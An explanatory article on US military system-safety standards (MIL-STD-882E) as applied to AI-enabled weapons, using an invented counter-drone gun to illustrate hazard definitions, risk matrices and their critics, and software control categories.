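# Standards for military risk assessment of AI systems

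## The documents, the bodies behind them and the basic terms

Military risk assessment means working out how a weapon, vehicle or other system could cause unintended harm, how severe and likely that harm would be, and who may accept the remaining risk. Armed forces did this for machinery and ordinary software long before they began adding machine-learning models to their systems. They still mostly use the same standards for AI-enabled systems, meaning systems in which an AI component performs at least one function.

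In the United States the central document is MIL-STD-882, the system safety standard of the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025. The first edition, published in July 1969, made a safety programme mandatory for every product and system that DoD bought, as Robert E. Smith recounted at a defence industry conference. The 1977 revision added the probability of a hazard and the idea that somebody has to accept the risk. The current edition is *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which DoD amended in September 2023. None of the 49 definitions in the 2012 text concerns AI or machine learning, so an engineer who assesses an AI-enabled system has to describe it in terms that DoD chose for other machines.

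### An invented example

The example throughout is a made-up counter-drone gun that guards a military airfield near a town. Radar and cameras follow objects in the air and produce tracks, each recording one object's position and movement. A classifier, which is a learned model, sorts the tracks into hostile drones and other aircraft. In mode A, the gun fires only after an operator confirms that particular firing. In mode B, it fires automatically at whatever the classifier labels hostile.

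Under MIL-STD-882E, a system includes the people and data it needs to do its job, as well as hardware and software. Engineers therefore assess the operator in mode A as part of the system.

### Hazard, mishap, harm and risk

MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that unintentionally causes death, injury, occupational illness, property damage or destruction, or environmental damage. Environmental damage counts even when it comes from a planned event. Destroying a hostile drone with the gun is not a mishap, because the destruction is intended.

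If the classifier tends to mistake low, slow helicopters for drones, that tendency is a hazard from the day the gun goes into service, even if no helicopter ever comes near. If an air ambulance then crosses the airfield and the gun shoots it down because the classifier labels it hostile, the shootdown is the mishap. Safety engineers call the reason for the tendency, perhaps a shortage of helicopters in the training data, a causal factor. A gun that has never had a mishap can still have many hazards, and the purpose of listing them is to act before a mishap happens.

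Under the previous edition, the Department of Defense's (DoD's) *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2000), a contract that cited the standard without further detail imposed only the general requirements, which did not include the definitions. When DoD's safety staff revised the standard, they made the definitions mandatory too, partly to reduce confusion between mishap, hazard and risk, according to 2009 conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). They also increased the number of definitions from 14 to 49, according to a later set of NDIA slides.

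Risk is "a combination of the severity of the mishap and the probability" that it will happen. Both terms refer to the mishap, so engineers treat the classifier's tendency to mistake helicopters for drones as an existing condition and estimate how often it will end with a wrecked aircraft. That depends on the classifier, on how many helicopters pass and, in mode A, on how often the operator catches the mistake.

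MIL-STD-882E has no separate definition of harm, and other standards differ on what it covers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares several of them. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, limits harm to physical injury to people. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss" instead, which also covers property, animals and the environment. DoD's list of mishap results is closer to UL 4600's definition.

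DoD's 2023 amendment, known as Change 1, added a definition of *civilian* harm. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), it covers deaths and injuries of civilians and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations "during the conduct of hostilities". Civilian harm and mishaps overlap, but an event can be one without being the other. If the gun shoots down the air ambulance in peacetime, that is a mishap but not civilian harm under this definition. If a commander foresees civilian deaths in an attack and goes ahead, those deaths are civilian harm, but whether they are "unintentional" enough to count as a mishap is open to argument. DoD's policy instruction of December 2023 has a wider definition, which omits the phrase about hostilities. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) sets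 it beside the definition in the standard.

Residual risk is the risk left after engineers have done what they can to remove a hazard or make its consequences rarer or milder. Under MIL-STD-882D, a programme had to report its "residual mishap risk" to the appropriate authority and get that authority's acceptance. MIL-STD-882E does not define the term, but it defines three others for risk at different points in a programme. Initial risk is the first assessment, which stays fixed as a baseline. Target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach. Event risk is the risk on a particular occasion, such as a test or the first fielding, for a specified configuration of hardware and software. The event risk at fielding comes closest to what most people mean by residual risk.

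An acceptable risk here is one that the official with the right authority will take without asking for more mitigation. The definition includes no number. ISO 26262 instead defines unacceptable risk by society's moral standards, a test that is at least in principle separate from one official's willingness to take the risk.

### How a learned model differs from written code

When ordinary software does something dangerous, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines, compare them with the requirement and correct them. This isn't possible with a learned model, because its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers on a set of examples, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up following. The gun's classifier, for example, might sort thousands of tracks correctly and then fail on one kind of aircraft, in one kind of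 light, that its training data lacked. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will run into conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new cases, but retraining changes the weights and can change behaviour that was fine before. The National Academies therefore advise evaluating a retrained model under the old conditions as well as the new ones.

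Some definitions of a hazard are hard to apply to AI errors. As Koopman and Widen point out, a hazard in ISO 26262 has to come from a malfunction, which means a failure or a departure from what the designers intended. A classifier that mistakes a helicopter for a drone may have no broken part and no bug. A companion standard, ISO 21448, fills some of this gap by covering "functional insufficiencies", which are incomplete specifications or technical limits that produce dangerous behaviour under certain triggering conditions. MIL-STD-882E already covers such errors because it defines a hazard as any condition that could lead to a mishap.

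Its definition of software includes computer data as well as instructions, so it also covers a model's weights. It seems to follow that a retrained classifier is a new software configuration, and that accepting the event risk of the old one does not automatically cover the new one.

### Six questions and the instruments that answer them

Military assessors have a separate instrument for each of these questions:

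- How bad would a mishap be, and how likely is it? The risk matrix, a table that turns a severity category and a probability level into a risk level.
- How much control does the software have? The software control category, a grade from 1 to 5 that helps to fix how deeply engineers must analyse and test the software.
- When in the system's life does the work fall due? The list of life-cycle stages, such as concept, development, use and retirement.
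- How will people use the system? The concept of operations (ConOps), a document that sets out who will use it, for what, where and under what conditions.
- On what evidence does the rating rest? Test results, and in some countries an assurance case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.
- Who accepts the risk that is left? The risk acceptance authority, the official entitled to accept risk at that level.

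### Which documents bind, and whom

These instruments sit in documents of very unequal force. For policy inside DoD the governing text is the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), an instruction about how to write instructions. It provides for five types of formal "issuance". One of them, the administrative instruction, concerns the running of headquarters offices. The other four are these:

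| Document | Who approves it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, with an exception for some organisational charters | Policy, delegations of authority and responsibilities, but no procedures | Due for an update or cancellation within 10 years |
| Instruction | A principal staff assistant, such as an under secretary | Policy and responsibilities in that official's field, sometimes with general procedures | The same |
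| Manual | A principal staff assistant, that official's principal deputy, or certain other Senate-confirmed officials | Detailed procedures for carrying out existing policy | The same |
| Directive-type memorandum | Anyone from the Secretary down to a principal deputy, depending on the content | Policy or procedures too urgent for the normal process | Two years, unless DoD extends it |

The Secretary and Deputy Secretary can also set policy in a memorandum that is not an issuance and skips the drafting and coordination process. Such a memorandum may carry more weight than a hundred-page manual.

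Guidebooks, by contrast, only advise. The Department of Defense (DoD) issuances website lists the formal types of issuance, and guides are not among them. A guidebook gains force only when a binding document requires people to consult it. For example, engineers must consult DoD's software safety handbook because a DoD instruction on engineering requires it.

Military standards are a different type of document, which DoD issues under the Defense Standardization Program. The Department of Defense's *Defense Standardization Program (DSP) Procedures* (2014) sets the program's rules for standards, specifications, handbooks and international agreements. MIL-STD-882E is not binding on its own, but a contract can make it so. If DoD cites the standard in a contract without adding further requirements, the contractor must follow only Sections 3 and 4, which contain the definitions and the general requirements,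 including the severity and probability tables. The tasks in the rest of the standard are optional. The company that builds the counter-drone gun would therefore have to identify and record the gun's hazards under any contract that cites the standard, but it would owe DoD a formal safety assessment report only if the contract required one.

Policy can also require the use of the standard. Under DoD Instruction 5000.88, which DeLuca and Vega summarise, a programme's lead systems engineer "will apply MIL-STD-882E methodology" to safety risks. This duty applies to DoD's own staff, whatever the terms of the contract.

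DoD staff once put standards into contracts automatically, which often raised costs and held back new technology, according to *Document Waivers*, an official page of questions and answers. In the 1990s DoD therefore made programmes obtain a waiver before they could require a detailed standard. It dropped that rule in September 2014, though it still encourages staff to think before citing a standard.

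Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary but become binding when a law, a contract or a defence ministry adopts them. DoD policy is to make "maximum use" of standards from outside government, according to the Defense Standardization Program's *Policy and Guidance*. Engineers sometimes use these standards to fill gaps in the military standard. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), for instance, proposes using the road-vehicle standard in military programmes because MIL-STD-882E offers little detail on which mitigation suits which level of risk.

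### Who looks after MIL-STD-882E

Under the Department of Defense's instruction on standardization, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets the department's standardization policy and appoints an executive who chairs the Defense Standardization Council. The Air Force drafts and publishes MIL-STD-882E. Since 2021, a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group with members from all the services has been deciding what to do with the standard.

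The group first had to check whether DoD could do without its own standard, because US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where that is lawful and practical. Hales, an analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, described the search. The group found 31 candidates and drew up ten elements that any replacement had to have. Only one candidate looked viable, an industry standard called GEIA-STD-0010, and the group rejected it in December 2022. The standard had no mandatory risk matrix, did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it, and was worded too loosely to bind a contractor. These are good reasons, and they show that DoD wants a safety standard to impose requirements as well as teach engineers good practice.

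The group's technical experts then went through MIL-STD-882E and listed 62 gaps, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). If the group recommends keeping the standard and the Council agrees, the Air Force will write a new edition, 882F, in instalments. In June 2026 the current edition was still MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, published as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A safety supplement of 1 May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refers to that edition for the meaning of a "High" risk.

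## The severity and probability matrix

"High" is one of four ratings in a table that engineers use in the third of eight steps of system safety work. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), calls these steps elements and puts them in this order:

1. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards. They also set up a hazard tracking system, which records every hazard, its ratings, the mitigations and the acceptance of risk.
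2. They look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the people, the intended use and the surroundings, with the help of mishap records from similar systems.
3. They assess the risk of each hazard by giving the possible mishap a severity category and a probability level.
4. They list possible mitigations and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. They choose among the mitigations, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and put them into effect.
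6. They check that each mitigation is in place and that it works.
7. The official with the right authority accepts the risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it.
8. After fielding, the programme office watches for changes and new hazards, and goes back for a fresh acceptance if a risk turns out to be higher than it thought.

This is only the typical sequence. Engineers often have to go back, for instance when a mitigation for one hazard creates another.

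The matrix was a later addition to the standard. McAllister and Turner report in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* that neither the 1969 nor the 1977 edition had a table combining severity with probability.

### Severity categories

To choose a severity category, engineers ask what the mishap could do to people, to the environment and in money. Meeting any one of the criteria is enough:

| Category | People | Environment | Money |
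|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible impact | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible impact | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible impact | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
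| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Catastrophic, the top severity category, has no upper limit. It covers shooting down an air ambulance with four people on board as well as an airliner with two hundred. It also covers losing an uncrewed friendly drone worth $12 million.

### Probability levels

The standard describes each probability level in words, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. An appendix adds example numbers:

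| Level | One item, over its life | Whole fleet | Example band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 0.1 or more |
| B Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 0.01 to just under 0.1 |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | 0.001 to just under 0.01 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | One in a million to just under 0.001 |
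| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under one in a million |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen, because the hazard is gone | The same | None |

The bands are only an example. The only figure in the binding text is for Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Under that text, real data on how often something happens is preferable to the verbal definitions, which are used when there is no such data. A programme that uses numbers must document what they mean.

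The bands also differ greatly in width. Probable and Occasional each cover a factor of ten, while Remote covers a factor of a thousand.

### The matrix

The severity category and the probability level together make a code, such as 1D for Catastrophic and Remote. The matrix gives each code a risk level:

| Severity | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable | F Eliminated |
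|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2 Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3 Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4 Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

Programmes must use these tables unless their service formally approves an alternative derived from them. "Low" appears only in the Negligible row, so a hazard that could make someone miss a single day of work rates at least Medium unless engineers eliminate it or reduce its severity.

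The worst hazard of the counter-drone gun is that it might fire on a crewed aircraft. People could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. If the engineers judge the probability to be Remote, the code is 1D and the risk is Serious. If they then make the mishap a thousand times less likely, the probability becomes Improbable, but the risk is still Medium. As long as a mishap could kill someone, only eliminating the hazard can lower the rating below Medium. Under the standard, doctrine, training, warnings and protective equipment cannot be used to eliminate a hazard.

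This floor is useful because it keeps every potentially lethal hazard on record and requires an official to accept it. But it also means that the rating stays the same however far the probability falls below one in a million. Civil aircraft electronics have to meet a catastrophic fault rate of about one in a billion, according to Hobbs and Li's *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). On the DoD matrix, a gun that met that figure would get the same Medium rating as one just below one in a million.

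### The order of preference for mitigations

In element 4, engineers look for mitigations in order of preference, from the most effective kind to the least. They move down the list when a more effective kind is not feasible or does not reduce the risk enough.

1. **Remove the hazard by choosing another design or material.** DoD could protect the airfield with a device that jams the radio links of drones, and then there would be no gun to fire at anybody. The jammer might interfere with aircraft radios, which would be a new hazard to assess.
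2. **Change the design so that the mishap is less severe or less likely.** Mechanical stops could keep the barrel from pointing at the path that aircraft follow when they land.
3. **Add an engineered feature or device.** A separate check could block the gun from firing at any aircraft whose transponder, a radio that broadcasts its identity, marks it as civil.
4. **Add a warning device.** An alarm could alert the operator when a crewed aircraft comes within range.
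5. **Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** The standard advises against relying on these alone when the severity is Catastrophic or Critical.

The transponder check should arguably rank above retraining the classifier, even though retraining seems to belong second, since adding more helicopters to the training data changes the design to make the mishap less likely. The classifier is a learned model, so nobody can tell from its new weights which helicopters it will still mistake for drones, whereas the transponder check is a short piece of written code that engineers can inspect line by line.

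Hobbs and Li, who worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, favour this kind of check. They describe "run time assurance", in which a simple, fully understood monitor checks the output of a controller that is hard to verify and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. They expect this to be the most likely way to certify advanced control systems in the near term. Their main example, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, contains no machine learning. The hard-to-verify controller is the human pilot, and the system takes over when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots.

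The transponder check would not protect a helicopter whose transponder is broken or switched off, so the gun would still need other mitigations. A second copy of the classifier would probably be a poor mitigation, because two classifiers trained on the same data are likely to make the same mistake about the same helicopter. Aircraft designers often guard against failure by fitting three or four of the same component, but Hobbs and Li warn that AI can fail in unusual ways, for which such redundancy may not be the best remedy.

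The operator's confirmation in mode A combines two kinds of mitigation. The lock that keeps the gun from firing until somebody presses a button is an engineered feature, but pressing the button only for real drones depends on procedure and training, the least effective kind. The lock adds little protection if the operator has two seconds to decide and only the classifier's label to go on.

### What Change 1 added, and the planned revision

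Change 1, the September 2023 amendment, came from a wider DoD plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features that protect civilians, such as ways to make a weapon harmless, a pre-planned means of aborting it after launch, and an explosive yield that the user can adjust.

DoD's changes to the standard were more general. The foreword now includes reducing the risk of civilian harm among DoD's commitments, and adds people who plan for it to the specialists who should use the standard. The amendment also includes the new definition of civilian harm. In element 1, it adds civilian-harm requirements to a list of examples of what a programme has to identify, write into its specifications and pass on to subcontractors. Hales goes through the amendment paragraph by paragraph and does not list the three features among the changes.

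The summary by DeLuca and Vega mentions no change to the severity table, the probability table or the matrix, so the severity criteria of 2012 appear to stand. This makes no difference for deaths, because those criteria already classed any death, including a civilian's, as Catastrophic.

Under the new definition, engineers should also consider, as far as practicable, other kinds of civilian harm, such as effects on the services and infrastructure that civilian life depends on, but the severity table has no criterion for these effects. If stray shells from the gun cut the power line to the town's hospital, the engineers would count the repair bill and any injured patients, but not the loss of power itself. A programme could write a requirement to protect the power line, as Change 1 encourages, and still have to rate breaking it as only Negligible.

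A new edition, 882F, might fix this, but DoD had not decided by October 2024 whether to write one. The technical experts on the Joint System Safety Standards Working Group had ranked the 62 gaps they found by priority and suggested a rough correction for each. The voting members were due to discuss the list at six meetings between August and October 2024, but not to judge whether the corrections were right. DeLuca and Vega also mentioned a later edition, 882G, but gave no dates for either. They showed DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office among the specialist bodies attached to the group, so the group at least has AI expertise to draw on.

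An undated page from the under secretary's office, USD(R&E), still lists the group as working on the update, and engineers who assessed an AI-enabled system in 2026 were still using tables from 2012. In April 2023, representatives of the International Electrotechnical Commission briefed the group on a possible alternative for DoD, IEC 63187-1, a system safety standard for complex defence systems. The British Standards Institution published a version for comment, *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025), in September 2025.

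### The case against risk matrices

Many industries use risk matrices, and the main objections apply to nearly all of them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) traces the modern dispute to the risk analyst Tony Cox and his team, who showed mathematically that a matrix can be worse than random at identifying the greater risk.

DoD's own thresholds and example bands are enough to show how a matrix can get the order wrong. The simplest way to compare two possible losses is to multiply each by its probability, which gives the expected loss:

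| Loss | Probability | Expected loss | Code | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.01 | $1,000 | 3B | Serious |
| $9.9 million | 0.00099 | About $9,800 | 2D | Medium |
| $100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 cent | 3E | Medium |
| $99,000 | 0.009 | $891 | 4C | Low |

The $9.9 million risk has almost ten times the expected loss of the $100,000 risk above it but gets the lower rating, because the matrix doesn't account for where a risk lies within its severity and probability bands. The $100,000 risk is at the very bottom of both the Marginal and Probable bands, while the $9.9 million risk is close to the top of both Critical and Remote.

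Both pairs of ratings are still hard to justify if a very large loss can be worse than its expected value suggests. A $10 million loss might cripple a programme that could absorb a hundred losses of $100,000, but this makes the first pair look worse, since the larger loss has the lower rating. Size doesn't explain the second pair either, because the two losses are nearly equal and the one that is 90,000 times as likely still gets the lower rating.

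Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many very different risks end up with the same rating, which Cox called "range compression". *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, points out that this affects any scoring method that uses ranges.

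Range compression matters most when engineers want to know whether a mitigation was worth the money. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists this among the ordinary uses of a matrix, with people rating a risk again after adding a control to show that the control works. Suppose that a better camera cuts the chance of the gun firing on a crewed aircraft a hundredfold, from 5 in 10,000 to 5 in a million. The rating stays at Serious, because both probabilities count as Remote. Another change might cut the chance by less than a fifth, from 1.1 to 0.9 in a million, and lower the rating from Serious to Medium. A programme manager who has a review coming up and can fund only one of these changes has a reason to choose the second, even though it reduces the risk far less.

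A risk matrix can be worse than useless when severe mishaps are rare and mild ones are common. Severity and probability are then negatively correlated, and choosing at random can rank risks better than the matrix does. A post by Eight to Late (2009) describes this mix of risks as quite common. Weapons seem likely to have it, because engineers work hardest to make lethal mishaps rare and tolerate more of the mild ones. The first pair in the table above is a small example.

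DoD's matrix passes the most modest test Cox proposed, that every risk with the top rating should be greater than every risk with the bottom one. With the example bands, and counting only money, a High risk always has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and a Low risk always has less than $1,000. But the matrix is poor at ranking most of the risks in between, which are rated Serious or Medium and occupy twelve of the twenty cells outside the Eliminated column. A Serious risk can have an expected loss of as little as $10, and Medium risks range from almost nothing to nearly $100,000, even without the open-ended Catastrophic row.

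All these calculations assume that engineers have numbers, but sometimes they have only words. Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpreted verbal descriptions of probability very differently even when they had guidelines on the meanings. It also cites an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of the answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If assessors of the gun also tend towards the middle of the scale, their choice between adjacent levels matters a lot, because going from Occasional to Remote lowers a lethal hazard from High to Serious.

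Official bodies don't agree on the words for probability either. Hobbs and Li compare DoD's levels with a NASA scale whose lowest level, "Not likely", covers any probability below 20%. A 15% chance is therefore "Not likely" on the NASA scale but "Frequent", the highest level, on DoD's example bands.

### What the defenders say

The risk writer Julian Talbot (2018) accepts much of this. He repeats Cox's list of limitations and adds that people who are inexperienced or biased, or who have an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. He defends the matrix on practical grounds, saying that it presents complicated information on one page and helps workshop groups reach a result in good time.

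Talbot (2023) argues in *What's wrong with risk matrices?* that many critics blame the matrix for flaws in how people use it. They may have used matrices badly themselves and assume that everyone else does too. Talbot also thinks that trusting a quantitative analysis without looking at its inputs is just as bad as looking at a matrix in isolation.

The second point is fair, because a guessed number is still a guess however precise it is, and using the matrix at least doesn't hide that. But the first point doesn't address the calculations above, because an engineer who rates a $9.9 million loss with a probability of 0.00099 as Medium has no agenda and is applying the standard correctly.

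A better defence of DoD's matrix is that a hazard with the wrong rating should still get some attention. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers are meant to eliminate every hazard if they can, and otherwise to reduce its risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow, rather than rank hazards and fix only the worst. The tracking system also holds the full assessment as well as the final risk level, so anyone who looks can see that one Medium hazard is a 1E, which could kill somebody, and another is a 4B, which could not.

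The defence of the matrix is weaker when officials decide whether to accept a risk. The risk level helps determine how senior the responsible official must be, and only Serious and High risks need the formal agreement of a representative of the users. If a Serious risk is wrongly rated Medium, it can therefore be accepted without the agreement of anyone representing the people exposed to it. DoD could avoid much of this problem by keeping the matrix as a summary and requiring programmes to show the underlying estimate beside it whenever they have one.

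### What "probability" can mean for a classifier

Many mechanical parts have a reasonably stable probability of failure. Engineers can measure how often one type of bolt breaks under a known load, then apply that rate to other bolts of the same type under the same load. A classifier has no single error rate of this kind, because the rate depends on the inputs it receives.

Suppose that the gun is in mode B, and that whenever the classifier labels a crewed aircraft hostile, the gun shoots it down. The chance of a mishap for each crewed aircraft that passes is then

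p = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …

where each *s* is the share of the traffic that one kind of aircraft makes up, and each *e* is the classifier's error rate on that kind. Say it mistakes 1 in 10 million airliners for a drone, and 1 in 1,000 low-flying helicopters at dusk. If one aircraft in 10,000 is such a helicopter and the rest are airliners, the two kinds contribute about 1 in 10 million each. The total is 2 in 10 million, which is Improbable, and the risk is Medium.

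Then a hospital opens in the town, and helicopters at dusk come to make up one in 100 aircraft. The total probability rises fiftyfold to about 1 in 100,000, which counts as Remote, so the risk is now Serious. The gun and the classifier's weights are the same as before. Under element 8 the programme office would have to notice the new traffic and seek a new acceptance, but the standard's list of things to watch mostly covers the system, its users and its missions. The list is not exhaustive, so the office may add local air traffic, and for this gun it should.

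The rating also depends on what the engineers divide by. MIL-STD-882E defines a frequency as the number of mishaps during a specified exposure, and its appendix suggests several kinds of exposure, including the life of one item, flight hours and missile firings. Take the gun before the hospital opened, and assume that 20,000 crewed aircraft pass it each year for 20 years. The expected number of mishaps over its life is 0.08, or roughly an 8% chance of one. Engineers could describe that same gun in at least four ways:

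| How the engineers express the probability | Result | Level | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a number, for each aircraft that passes | 2 in 10 million | Improbable | Medium |
| In words, over the life of one gun | Unlikely, but possible | Remote | Serious |
| As a number, over the life of one gun | 0.08 | Probable | High |
| In words, for a fleet of 50 such guns | About four mishaps, so "several times" | Occasional | High |

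The second and third rows contradict each other even though they use the same exposure. Probable means that the mishap will happen several times in the life of an item, which doesn't describe an 8% chance. The example numbers fit the verbal definitions only if the exposure is much shorter than a lifetime, and the appendix doesn't mention this. A contractor who wanted a Medium rating could get one without misreporting anything by counting each aircraft separately. An official who is asked to accept a Medium risk should therefore first ask what exposure the probability covers.

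Even with the exposure settled, the formula covers only the kinds of aircraft that somebody thought to list. If a kind was missing from both the training data and the tests, the engineers know neither its share of traffic nor the classifier's error rate on it, and any number they write down reflects only how confident they feel. The problem is worse with an enemy who wants the gun to fire on an airliner, because they will look for the conditions where the classifier is weakest and try to create them. Records of past traffic can't show how often that will happen.

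Engineers have to state the error rate they expect from an AI system before they can test it. Slides from the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR, 2021) advise that these expectations should include a likelihood that the system will succeed "most of the time". This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a likelihood of success means little without a description of the traffic, weather and opponents it assumes. A gun that was right only most of the time would also err far too often for its errors to be rated Improbable in the matrix.

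MIL-STD-882E, written before DoD had learned models in mind, covers part of the difficulty. It says the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine, and that engineers cannot take it from historical data as they do for hardware. Under the standard, engineers assessing software's contribution to a risk therefore keep the severity category but replace the probability level with a grade for how much control the software has.

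## Grading software by how much control it has

DoD calls this grade the software control category. It runs from 1, for software that can cause a mishap before anyone or anything can intervene, to 5, for software that doesn't affect safety. Engineers combine it with the severity category to get the software criticality index, which determines how much analysis and testing they must do.

### Why software gets no probability

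The Department of Defense dropped probability on the grounds that software has no useful failure history, which is a strong reason for written code. A program doesn't wear out as a bolt does. If it has a bug, it fails whenever it receives the triggering input and works the rest of the time. Most software serves a single application, so there may be no similar program whose record could show how often that input will occur.

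Under the US Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), engineers set the probability of a software failure to 1, instead of estimating it, when they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to cause a mishap. Suppose that in mode A of the counter-drone gun, an operator who sees a wrong label confirms the firing one time in 20. With the classifier's failure set to 1, the tree gives a 1 in 20 chance of a mishap for each crewed aircraft that passes. For mode B it gives 1, because software is the only safeguard. These numbers show how heavily each design depends on its software and are not forecasts.

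This reasoning applies less well to learned models. Nobody can measure how often an undiscovered bug will cause a failure, but engineers can test a classifier on 10,000 recordings of helicopters and count its mistakes. The resulting error rate holds only for helicopters like those in the test, so it can't replace the control category. Still, a method that assigns every failure a probability of 1 treats a classifier that errs once in a hundred cases the same as one that errs once in a million.

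### The five categories

MIL-STD-882E describes most of the categories twice, once for software that controls hardware and once for software that only informs people:

| Category | Software that controls hardware | Software that informs people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | It controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing can detect a problem and step in before the mishap | Not covered |
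| 2 Semi-autonomous | It controls such hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect a problem and step in | It displays information on which an operator must immediately take a set action to prevent or limit a mishap |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, and each defined hazardous condition has redundant, independent safeguards | It supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, and each hazardous condition has several redundant, independent safeguards |
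| 4 Influential | Not covered | It supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting |
| 5 No safety impact | It has no control over such hardware | It supplies no information that matters to safety |

Something is "safety-critical" if the mishap it could lead to is Catastrophic or Critical, and "safety-related" if the mishap is Marginal or Negligible.

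The standard's term for whatever steps in or completes a command is a "control entity". According to the glossary of the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, it can be a person or another piece of software. A gun that fires when two separate programs both command it to could therefore be in category 3 without human supervision, while a gun with an operator at the button could be in category 2. The scale measures how directly a software error can lead to a mishap, not how much control a person has. DoD's separate policy on autonomous weapons covers human judgement over the use of force.

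Engineers grade each function of the software separately. They find the functions that matter through a functional hazard analysis, listing everything the system does and asking what would happen if each function failed. Under the joint authorities' guide, they consider four kinds of failure: the function doesn't happen, it works wrongly, it happens out of sequence, or it happens at the wrong time. For example, a hostile drone may get through if the gun's classifier produces no label, and the gun may fire on a helicopter if the label is wrong. Engineers assign each function the severity of its worst possible failure, which for the classifier is Catastrophic.

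### From category to required checks

The software criticality matrix combines the two grades into an index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most work:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
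| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index carries a level of rigor, meaning a minimum depth of analysis and testing. If the programme leaves any of that work unspecified or incomplete, Table VI of the standard assigns a risk level to the software's contribution:

| Index | What engineers must analyse | What they must test | Risk level if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth tests aimed at safety | High |
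| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | The same | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | The same | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing | Tests aimed at safety | Low |
| 5 | Nothing, once safety engineers have confirmed the grade | Nothing | None |

When work is missing, the programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal assessment so that the right official can accept the risk. A programme may use different tables only with its service's approval, and DoD advises that the replacements should require at least as much work.

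DoD refers engineers to two other documents for the details of the analyses. One is the Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook, which comes from a working group of the US military services. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, also lists it as a framework for software safety. The other is AOP-52, NATO's guidance on the safety of software in "munitions related computing systems", which would include the gun. If either document conflicts with MIL-STD-882E, the standard prevails.

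### Grading the gun

In mode B, the classifier's label fires the gun. If nothing can intervene, the classifier is in category 1, and its index is 1 because somebody could die.

Mode A is harder to grade. The operator has to complete the command, as category 3 requires, but category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each defined hazardous condition. The engineers could defend category 3, which gives an index of 2, if the transponder check is a separate circuit and the operator has enough time to study a camera picture that doesn't pass through the classifier.

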